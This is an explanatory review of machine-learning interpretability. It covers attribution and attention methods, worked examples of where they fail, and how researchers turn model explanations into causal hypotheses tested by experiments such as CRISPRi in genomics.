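# From a model's explanation to a tested mechanism: using interpretability results as hypotheses for experiments

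## What an explanation of a model does and does not say about the world

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Some researchers want to understand the model itself, for instance why a language model refuses one request and grants another. Others use the model to study something else. A network that can predict how active a gene will be from a stretch of DNA has probably learned something about how cells control their genes, and a biologist would like to know what. In both cases, the result is an explanation of the model. Determining how much it reveals about cells, patients or anything else outside the model takes another kind of evidence.

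### Trained models and explanations of them

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a medical record or a DNA sequence, and returns a prediction of an outcome. During training, an algorithm compares the predictions with known outcomes in many examples and adjusts the function's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the error. The algorithm gets no information about why any outcome occurred. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses statistical decision theory to work out what such training can achieve at best. A model that perfectly minimises squared error returns E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among all cases with the same input X. At best, a model trained to give probabilities returns P(Y | X), the share of such cases in which each outcome occurs. Both quantities describe how outcomes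 are associated with inputs, but not what would happen if somebody changed X.

Their running example is a fictional researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, using real data on students in Portuguese schools. She first fits a straight line: predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade). Both numbers have a clear meaning: a student with an average Portuguese grade can expect 10.46 out of 20 in mathematics, and each further point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points. She then trains a small neural network on all the student attributes in the data, and the mean squared error on unseen students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The network predicts better, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about students, because a high value of one weight may raise or lower the prediction depending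 on all the others. Interpreting the network therefore requires methods that examine the model from outside.

An interpretability output is anything such a method reports about why a model gave its answer. The most common kind is a set of attribution scores, with one number for each part of the input representing its contribution to one output. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, also provide attention weights, each of which is the share the network gives to one position in its input when it updates another. Other methods report features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that a researcher has named. A peak is a place where attribution or attention is well above its surroundings, and scientists tend to notice peaks first.

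Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the attribution methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each score depends on choices such as the reference input against which the method measures a contribution. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating attributions as causal effects. Most methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. Interpreting these associations causally requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which hold even less often.

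An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. Even by this stricter standard, the explanation only has to match the model. If the model has learned something false about patients, a faithful explanation will contain the same error.

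### Causes and mechanisms

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the account its modern form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the familiar example of a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on storms, so the reading predicts storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where we observe that X is x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when we set X to x. For the barometer, only the first probability depends on x.

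Air pressure is a confounder here because it affects both the feature and the outcome, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example closer to computer prediction. "Wet ground" is a useful input for forecasting tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, but wetting the ground would not make it rain.

Some changes to X make poor tests of whether X influences Y. An experimenter might check the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle, in which case the needle's position will still correlate with storms. Or a drug might do nothing, while giving it helps patients through a placebo effect. In both cases the outcome varies with X although X has no influence on it. The account therefore requires a "surgical" intervention, which alone determines X, affects Y only through X, shares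 no cause with Y, and leaves Y's other causes unchanged. Real experiments meet these conditions only approximately, and researchers use control groups to detect violations.

Philosophers have objected that this account explains causation in terms of causation, since to intervene on X is already to cause a change in it. They are right, and defenders mostly concede that the account does not reduce causal talk to anything simpler. But experimenters can still use it, because they can know that a change to X could affect Y only through X without yet knowing whether X affects Y.

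On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for a phenomenon. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gave a similar definition, with examples from neurobiology and molecular biology. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb the infrared and keep the heat in. Someone who knows only that more carbon dioxide makes the planet warmer knows a cause, but not the parts of the mechanism or what each of them does to the next.

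Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers who call their work "mechanistic" aim for explanations in this sense. They value such explanations because they show where one could intervene to change the result. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They compare it to an organism, which can be described correctly in terms of both organs and molecules.

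### Four claims about a feature

If an attribution method shows a peak on feature X, a researcher might make any of four claims, each committing them to more about the world than the one before.

1. The model's output depends on X.
2. X predicts the outcome in new data.
3. Changing X changes the outcome in the world.
4. X does so through named parts and steps.

A researcher can determine whether a model's output depends on X using only the model, by altering X in the input and observing the prediction. This is called an in silico perturbation. Showing that X predicts the outcome requires independent validation, meaning a test on evidence that was not used to train the model or produce the explanation. Showing that changing X changes the outcome requires an experiment that changes X, or careful inference from data in which X changed for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A claim about the mechanism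 needs evidence for its parts and steps.

A stronger claim does not strictly imply the weaker ones. A feature can predict the outcome well without the model using it, and a true cause can fail to predict the outcome if a second effect cancels it. The common mistake is to assert a stronger claim with evidence only for a weaker one.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) trace that mistake through research on language models. They use Pearl's "ladder" of questions: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to support a claim about the next. In their example, a researcher can tell from the activity in one layer whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that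 layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal, because something in an earlier layer may cause both the activity and the refusal. If the researcher replaces the activity and refusals rise, that establishes an effect for the prompts tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new kinds of attack.

### A marker that predicts and does nothing

Suppose half of all people have a condition A that determines an outcome Y, so everyone with A develops Y and nobody else does. Nobody has measured A, but the records include a marker B that agrees with A in 90% of people with A and 90% of people without it. The counts for a thousand people are as follows.

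| | Marker B present | Marker B absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present, outcome occurs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| A absent, no outcome | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model receives only B. Its best predictions are 450/500 = 0.9 for people with the marker and 50/500 = 0.1 for people without it. An attribution method that measures against the average prediction of 0.5 gives B a score of +0.4 when the marker is present and −0.4 when it is absent. B receives the full attribution because it is the only input. This explanation is faithful because switching B from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9.

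The researchers then recruit a new cohort. A is just as common there and B follows it just as closely, so P(Y = 1 | B = 1) is again 0.9. They will probably also report an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a random pair of one person with the outcome and one without, the probability that the first has the marker and the second lacks it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the model then ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.18, the two have the same marker status. Such ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

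Now suppose an experimenter sets B to 1 in all thousand people, for example by injecting B if it is a protein in the blood. A does not change, and 500 people develop the outcome, as before. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.5, and setting B to 0 also gives 0.5. The model predicts 0.9 for everybody when it is given the records with B set to 1. Changing B from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.8 but does not affect the outcome. Both results are causal, but the first is about the model and the second is about the people. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that many interpretability papers on causality deal only with effects on the prediction.

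Measuring A would have exposed the problem. Everyone with A develops the outcome, with or without B, and a model given both inputs could ignore B. Testing more cohorts would not have exposed the problem as long as B kept following A, and a better attribution method would not have helped because the one in use made no error.

Freiesleben and colleagues do allow that a predictive model can sometimes support a causal conclusion. It can if its inputs include the variables needed to remove the confounding, as A would here, or if its inputs are causally independent of one another and cause the outcome. It can also if it is trained on data that include interventions, using a method that looks for relations that stay stable under them. Each case requires knowledge about the world that cannot come from the model and seldom comes with hospital records.

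### Discovering something about the model, or about the domain

A model mechanism is the set of interacting parts inside a trained model that produce one of its behaviours. In the marker example, the model only reads B and returns 0.9 or 0.1. A domain mechanism is the set of interacting parts in the world that produce the phenomenon the model predicts. In the example, A leads to the outcome and B plays no part.

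Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist on this difference in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They describe a mechanism found in a model as "first, a source of hypotheses" about the domain its training data came from, because the model may use representations or computations unlike those that generated the data. Interpretability can contribute a hypothesis precise enough to yield predictions. Researchers then have to test those predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, where they can, independently of the model, with new datasets, interventions or measurements in the domain.

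Finding a model's mechanism is already hard. Hu and colleagues note that a network's internal activity can hold information that the network never uses for its output, and that showing that a part matters may not show what it does. These are the main difficulties for someone who studies language models, because the model's behaviour is what they want to explain. For them, "changing X" means changing something inside the network, which is quick and repeatable. A biologist who has understood the network still has to run experiments on the cells.

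In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that prediction alone is not scientific discovery, which depends on uncovering the reusable mechanisms that generate observations. They propose building models around such mechanisms from the start, which may turn out to be better than explaining predictive models afterwards. But they say current machine learning is still organised around predictive mappings, so the gap between model and domain remains for anyone explaining the models now in use.

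### The biology of gene control

Many of the explanations that researchers have tested with physical experiments come from genomics, so readers need a few of its terms. DNA is a long molecule whose sequence of four bases (adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine) encodes information. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription, and then builds the protein from the RNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) calls this one-way flow of information the central dogma of molecular biology. A gene's expression is its activity, which biologists often measure by how much RNA the cell makes from it.

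Only about 2% of the human genome's three billion bases code for proteins (Thomas and Buecker, 2023, *What is an enhancer?*), and a sizable part of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Transcription starts at a gene's promoter, which often drives only a low level of transcription on its own. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise this level, often from thousands of bases away. Their activity comes from motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins, called transcription factors, recognise and bind. Once bound, transcription factors recruit other proteins that help to start transcription.

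Suppose a model predicts a gene's expression from DNA sequence, and its attributions peak over one motif. The weakest claim is that the prediction depends on the motif. A stronger claim is that the motif predicts expression in data the model was not trained on. A still stronger claim is that deleting the motif from living cells would lower the gene's expression. A full account of the mechanism would include the transcription factor that binds to the motif, the partners it recruits and the promoter on which they act.

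Biologists already face a similar marker problem when they search for enhancers. Active enhancers tend to lie in accessible, loosely packed DNA, and the proteins around them tend to carry characteristic chemical marks, so researchers use these signs to identify candidates. Thomas and Buecker report that not all candidates found this way affect gene expression at their natural location in the genome.

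One way to test a candidate enhancer is to silence it with CRISPRi, which represses a chosen gene or stretch of DNA without cutting it. CRISPRi uses a disabled form of Cas9, a protein that normally cuts DNA, joined to a protein segment that represses transcription. A short guide RNA brings the pair to its target. If the target is an enhancer, expression of the gene it regulates should fall. *Discovery of oligodendrocyte enhancers that regulate Sox10 expression* applied this test to five candidate enhancers of the gene Sox10, using four different guides for each. The comparison cells received scrambled guides, which have no specific target in the mouse genome, to reveal any effect of the procedure itself.

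Thomas and Buecker warn that CRISPRi silencing can spread to neighbouring elements, in which case the drop in expression may result from silencing a neighbour rather than the target. *A robust cis-regulatory network ensures Otx2 expression during retinal development* states that the silencing does not spread far, though even a short spread matters where several weak enhancers sit close together.

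A finding of no change is also hard to interpret, because one enhancer can compensate for the loss of another. When the Otx2 researchers used conventional CRISPR, which does cut DNA, on two of the gene's enhancers, far fewer cells expressed the Otx2 protein after three days. The loss did not last, probably because other enhancers took over.

Silencing or deleting an element shows whether the gene needs it in its normal surroundings. To find out whether the element is enough to activate a gene, researchers use a reporter assay, in which they place it beside a test gene and measure the response. The two tests can give different results. Thomas and Buecker describe three elements near the alpha-globin genes that have little or no enhancer activity of their own, yet deleting all three strongly reduces the genes' expression.

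## How attribution scores and attention peaks are computed

When researchers cut two of the Otx2 gene's enhancers, other enhancers probably made up for the loss. A trained model can contain the same kind of backup, and attribution methods differ in how they treat it. The simplest case is a model with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Let x₁ be 1 if a DNA sequence contains a certain motif and 0 if it doesn't, define x₂ the same way for a second motif, and let f(x₁, x₂) be the predicted activity of a gene. Either motif is enough for full activity, and having both adds nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show where some attribution methods fail. The calculations below use a sequence with both motifs, so f(1, 1) = 1. For methods that need a baseline,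 they use a sequence with neither motif, where f(0, 0) = 0.

### Slight changes and single changes

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass through a network gives the gradients for all its inputs. Researchers often multiply each gradient by the value of the input, which gives gradient times input:

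scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this score is the coefficient times the input's value, which is what the input adds to the total. But most networks are not linear. At (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either input doesn't change the output. Both gradients are therefore 0, and both motifs score 0. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that people usually want to know the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially, which a gradient predicts only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change.

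In silico mutagenesis directly measures how replacing a letter of the DNA sequence changes the model's prediction. The researcher tries each of the three alternative letters at every position, one at a time, and runs the model again after each replacement, so a sequence of 200 letters takes 600 extra predictions. The results are easy to compare with experiments because a biologist could make the same mutation in a cell. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* that a high score for a motif doesn't show that a transcription factor binds there.

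In the example, a mutation that destroys the first motif leaves the prediction at f(0, 1) = 1, so that motif's score is 0. The second motif's score is also 0. The prediction falls from 1 to 0 only when the researcher destroys both motifs.

### Dividing the difference from a baseline

Another family of methods starts from the whole difference between the prediction and the prediction at a baseline x′, and divides it among the inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

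IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 1 while α is below ½, because the sum 2α is below the ceiling, and 0 beyond that. The average gradient is ½, so each motif scores 0.5. The two scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and that holds for almost any network. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

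Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT reaches the same result with finite differences. It compares every unit's activity on the input with its activity on the baseline, and gives each connection a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input. The small network computes f with one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and returns 1 − h. Between baseline and input, 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to −1 while h falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. Each motif accounts for half of the fall in 1 − x₁ − x₂, and so for 0.5 of the output. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores if their internal arrangement differs.

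SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S, out of n features in all. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. The weights make this the average effect of adding feature i over every order in which the features could arrive. With two motifs there are two orders. If the first motif arrives first, it raises the prediction from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second gets the full 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5. The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP software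 samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

| Method | What it measures | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Effect of a slight change, scaled by the input | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one motif | Drop in the prediction when that motif alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline, along a straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
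| DeepLIFT | Share of the same difference, unit by unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the motif, over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing both motifs | Drop in the prediction when both go | 1 jointly | 1 jointly |

Whether the three baseline methods agree depends on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output needs both inputs. Integrated gradients assign the whole difference to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the line from baseline to input. Shapley values again give 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They also tried to show that only integrated gradients satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution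 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. A uniqueness proof doesn't establish whether those conditions are the right ones for a biologist's question.

### Why a missing peak does not show a missing role

A researcher who used only gradients or single mutations would see no peak on either motif and might conclude that the model ignores both, even though the prediction is 0 when both are removed. The zero scores are correct in that neither motif affects the prediction while the other is present. To find redundant causes, the researcher has to remove features together, and the number of combinations grows fast. Twenty candidate motifs make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

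Baseline methods do give redundant features some credit, but they divide it among them. If a sequence contains five copies of a motif and any one is enough, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each copy 0.2. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this in simulated DNA, where a motif's importance was distributed over all its copies in the sequence. A motif can therefore be the most important feature even if no single copy has a high score.

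A score of 0.5 also doesn't determine a motif's role. All three baseline methods give each motif 0.5 for both (x₁ + x₂)/2 and min(1, x₁ + x₂), but removing one motif halves the prediction only for the first function. Combining the baseline scores with single removals therefore distinguishes the two cases. If two motifs each score 0.5 under the baseline methods and 0 when removed singly, they are backups for each other.

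### Attention weights

Attention weights come out of a transformer's normal operation, so reading them costs almost nothing. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, give the standard account. For each position in the input, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. When it updates position i, it compares i's query with the key of every position j, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

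aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of each key vector, and softmax raises e to the power of each result, then divides each of these exponentials by their sum. The network then updates position i with the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A transformer does this in many parallel units, called heads, and repeats it over many layers.

One attention head with two positions can closely approximate f. Suppose a position's comparison result is 6 if it holds its motif and 0 if it doesn't, and its value is 1 or 0 accordingly. With both motifs present, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the output is 1. With only the first motif present, the first position's weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 1) ≈ 0.998, and so is the output. With neither, the weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the output is 0. The attention map is the same for the highest and lowest predictions because the weights measure how much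 the head draws on each position, not the value at that position. Some researchers therefore apply integrated gradients to the weights, with all weights at zero as the baseline, to estimate how much each weight contributes to the output, and call the result attention attribution.

### Attribution to features inside the model

A single letter or word is often too small a unit to interpret, so researchers also assign scores to features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activity h of one layer from a few active features at a time. If feature j has activity aⱼ and direction dⱼ, then h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ, where b is a constant. A first-order score for the feature is its activity times the rate at which the output changes along its direction:

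scoreⱼ = aⱼ × (dⱼ · ∂f/∂h)

This is gradient times input with features as the inputs, and it fails in the same way. If x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two features, each scores 0. If the autoencoder had instead learned one feature for "either motif", with activity min(1, x₁ + x₂), that feature would score 1. The scores therefore depend on how the autoencoder happened to divide up the layer's activity. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that autoencoders with different random starting points learn different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some tests. They work at Guide Labs, which builds the alternative they recommend, a language model trained from the start to pass its computation through named concepts. The model's score for an output word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The names can still be inaccurate, since, as Madsen and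 colleagues note, a variable labeled "sports" may also carry information about gender.

### Choices that move a peak

Two people can explain the same prediction and report different peaks without either making a mistake. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey). The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly from settings that are often left out of papers.

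The baseline is the setting that most clearly affects the scores. If the researcher measures f from the baseline (1, 0), a sequence that already has the first motif, the prediction is 1 at both ends of the line and both motifs score 0. Sarpong and Commey show a similar shift for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients give scores of 0.5 and 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from (1, 0). An input that equals its baseline value always scores 0, so if the baseline is a black image, no black pixel can be part of a peak. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the same sequence as the baseline, and they advise researchers to decide first what they want to measure differences against.

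A baseline should also resemble the inputs the model was trained on. Madsen and colleagues argue that zeros and random words are unlike anything in a language model's training data, so the change in output may reflect how the model behaves on nonsense. Their own model was trained on texts with words masked out, so a masked word is a familiar input.

Attribution scores also depend on which output is being explained. A classifier usually adds up evidence and then converts the total into a probability. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the total is x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 0 at baseline, where the probability is 0.5. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises to almost 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of about 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the increase is about the same but is split equally, so the score for x₁ halves even though its value has doubled. They recommend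 explaining the total instead of the probability. Many genomic models also have several outputs, one for each cell type or protein, and a peak applies to only one of them. In the simulated DNA, one output detected the motif of the transcription factor GATA1 and another detected that of TAL1. A TAL1 motif should have scored near zero for the GATA1 output, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, gave it positive importance.

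When inputs are correlated, attribution scores depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction among cases that share the known values, and then often simplify by treating the inputs as independent. Suppose a model returns x₁ and never reads x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, each being 1 in half of all cases. At (1, 1), the difference from the average prediction is 0.5. Under the original definition, learning x₂ is as informative as learning x₁, so each scores 0.25 even though the model ignores x₂. With the simplification, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0, but the calculation runs the model on cases with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which never occur in the data. Finding out what the model depends on still requires the simplified version, because the original measures what the features reveal about the prediction.

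A model produces many attention maps and a figure usually shows one, so the researcher must also choose a map or a way to combine them. If one head out of twelve puts a weight of 0.6 on a motif and the others put 0.01 there, the average is about 0.06 and the maximum is 0.6. A common way to combine layers is attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices together after adding a term for the information that bypasses attention. Heads also differ in usefulness. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) scored all 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of single cells, by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. The five best had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, against an average of 0.58. Choosing the best head after seeing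 the scores would overstate what attention recovers, unless the researcher then tests that head on other data.

Finally, researchers must choose how high a score has to be to count as a peak. Kendiukhov also varied the number of cells used to compute attention scores in another model, scGPT. With a cutoff that kept only the top-ranked links, recovery got worse in all nine runs as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 cells. Without a cutoff, the AUROC improved from 0.86 to 0.93 over the full range of sample sizes. Whether collecting more data appears to help therefore depends on which measure a paper reports.

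### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, language researchers routinely presented attention maps as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested this practice on recurrent networks, which read text word by word and were common before transformers. Attention correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, although those two measures agreed well with each other. When they shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, they often got nearly the same predictions. They argued that if very different maps lead to the same answer, none of them can be called the reason for it.

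Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but contested the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A network that reduces about 179 words to a single number can reach that number in many ways, so an alternative explanation is unsurprising, and finding one does not make the first false.

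On two news datasets, they found that models forced to give every word equal weight did almost as well as those with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one, by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall). Such tasks can't settle the dispute, since the models hardly need attention. Next, they passed the learned weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. When it had to pick out patients with diabetes from hospital notes, that network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's attention, so the original weights held information about which words mattered. They also trained whole models to predict like the original while attending differently. The attention of these models was a poor guide for the simple network on three of four datasets, including diabetes, where the network scored 0.503. On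 the fourth, about anaemia, it was as useful as the original's attention, despite being quite different.

Serrano and Smith later removed words in order of importance to see how soon a model changed its decision. Attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when they already have methods designed to measure importance.

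By 2025 the field had roughly adopted Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention provides at least "an" explanation, if not "the" explanation. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports this view as a consensus. *There is More to Attention* (2025) also starts from it, and filters attention maps statistically to make them more faithful. But the view doesn't specify when to trust an attention-based explanation, and results from 2026 suggest that this has to be settled case by case.

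*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a fake-speech detector that attends to the 13 layers of a speech model. The attention map hardly changed when the researchers recomputed it on 200 resampled sets of recordings. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention did more damage (a correlation of 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 and indistinguishable from zero. Thirteen layers is a small sample, but the result shows that an attention map can be stable without reflecting how much the detector depends on each layer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. Its attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so the attention maps did not distinguish failures from successes. For models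 that combine images and text, *AnswerMap* (2026) cites findings that attention is often high at "sink" positions irrelevant to the text and too low in the regions a question is about.

Transcription factors often work in pairs, and biologists hope that a high attention weight between two motifs could reveal such a pair. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, tested this on artificial DNA with known interactions. Each positive sequence contained three interacting pairs of motifs, 8 to 15 letters apart, while the motifs in negative sequences were at least 40 letters apart. After training a model to distinguish positive from negative sequences, they took the maximum attention over all heads, kept values above the mean, and looked for pairs with significantly higher attention in positive sequences than in negative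 ones.

Attention recovered real motif pairs. It beat an older method, which mutates one motif and recomputes the other's DeepLIFT score, when training included a penalty that concentrates the attention weights on few positions. Attention attribution did about as well as the raw weights. But recovery was far from complete. On a dataset with 60 kinds of pair, the basic model classified sequences with an AUROC of 0.88, but its list of pairs had an F1 score of only 0.33. Adding a recurrent layer raised the AUROC to 0.96 but the F1 score only to 0.36. Deeper models classified better but gave slightly worse lists. So a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its attention reveals the interactions behind the labels. The lists were also highly reproducible, with F1 scores that varied by less than 0.01 between training runs, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the errors.

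In real cells, attention can also be confounded by simple properties of each gene, such as its average expression. Kendiukhov measured how much of the agreement between Geneformer's attention and known regulatory links remained after accounting for these properties. In a line of human leukaemia cells, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the signal above chance. The AUROC for plain correlation between the genes' expression fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. The simple properties also predicted the results of CRISPR experiments better than attention did. A strong attention weight between two genes may therefore mostly reflect how active each gene is, rather than whether one regulates the other.

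## Checking that a peak comes from what the model learned

An attribution method returns a score for every input, whether or not the network has learned anything. The pattern in the scores may come partly from training and partly from the input data (as with Kendiukhov's attention weights), the network's architecture or the way the researcher counted the peaks. Before writing down a hypothesis, a researcher should check whether the peak also appears without training. The usual controls are to use a network with random weights, pick random features of the same kind, rank the features by some simple property, retrain the network from other random starting points, and delete the top-ranked inputs to see whether the prediction changes.

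Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, applied all of these to a network that classifies tumour samples into 33 types. Its input is the activity of 60,660 genes, and its accuracy on test samples is 93.1%. Grundy ranked the genes for each tumour type by gradient times input. The ranking recovered genes that biologists already associate with particular organs, such as KLK3 (the gene for PSA, the protein in prostate cancer blood tests), ALB (albumin, from the liver) and TG (thyroglobulin, from the thyroid).

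Grundy then compared the top genes with published "perturbation signatures", lists of genes whose activity changes after an intervention such as treating cells with a drug or disabling a gene. Grundy found 54 associations stronger than chance, at a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of those reported. These associations suggest that the classifier has learned some cancer biology, but the controls make that evidence look weaker than it does on its own.

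| Ranking of the genes | Significant associations | Fall in margin after replacing the top ten genes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, trained network | 54 | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | More than random genes | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | More than random genes | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient, trained network | 0 | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with matched expression | 14.9 on average | Less than 1 |

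The margin is how far the correct tumour type's logit exceeds those of the competing types. Logits are the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities.

### Random weights

The first control is to run the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the peak reappears, the input and the architecture are enough to produce it, so it is not evidence of learning. In Grundy's study, the top genes of untrained networks were also significantly associated with the published signatures. These associations even differed between tumour types and matched the right tissues.

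The formula for gradient times input suggests why. The score of gene i is xᵢgᵢ, where xᵢ is its activity and gᵢ the gradient. If the weights are random, the gradient is a random number of about the same typical size for every gene, so the expected size of the score is

E|xᵢgᵢ| = |xᵢ| × E|gᵢ|

and the second factor hardly differs between genes. On average, the ranking follows activity. Albumin is among the most active genes in liver tissue, so it will tend to come out near the top for liver tumours even if the network knows nothing about livers.

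Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found the same effect in image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. The plain gradient map changed, as it should. The map from guided backpropagation, the method that gave importance to the wrong motif in Shrikumar and colleagues' simulated DNA, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of their scores stopped matching the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but someone who only looked at the maps would have missed the change, because the outline of a bird in the picture was still visible after several rounds of randomisation.

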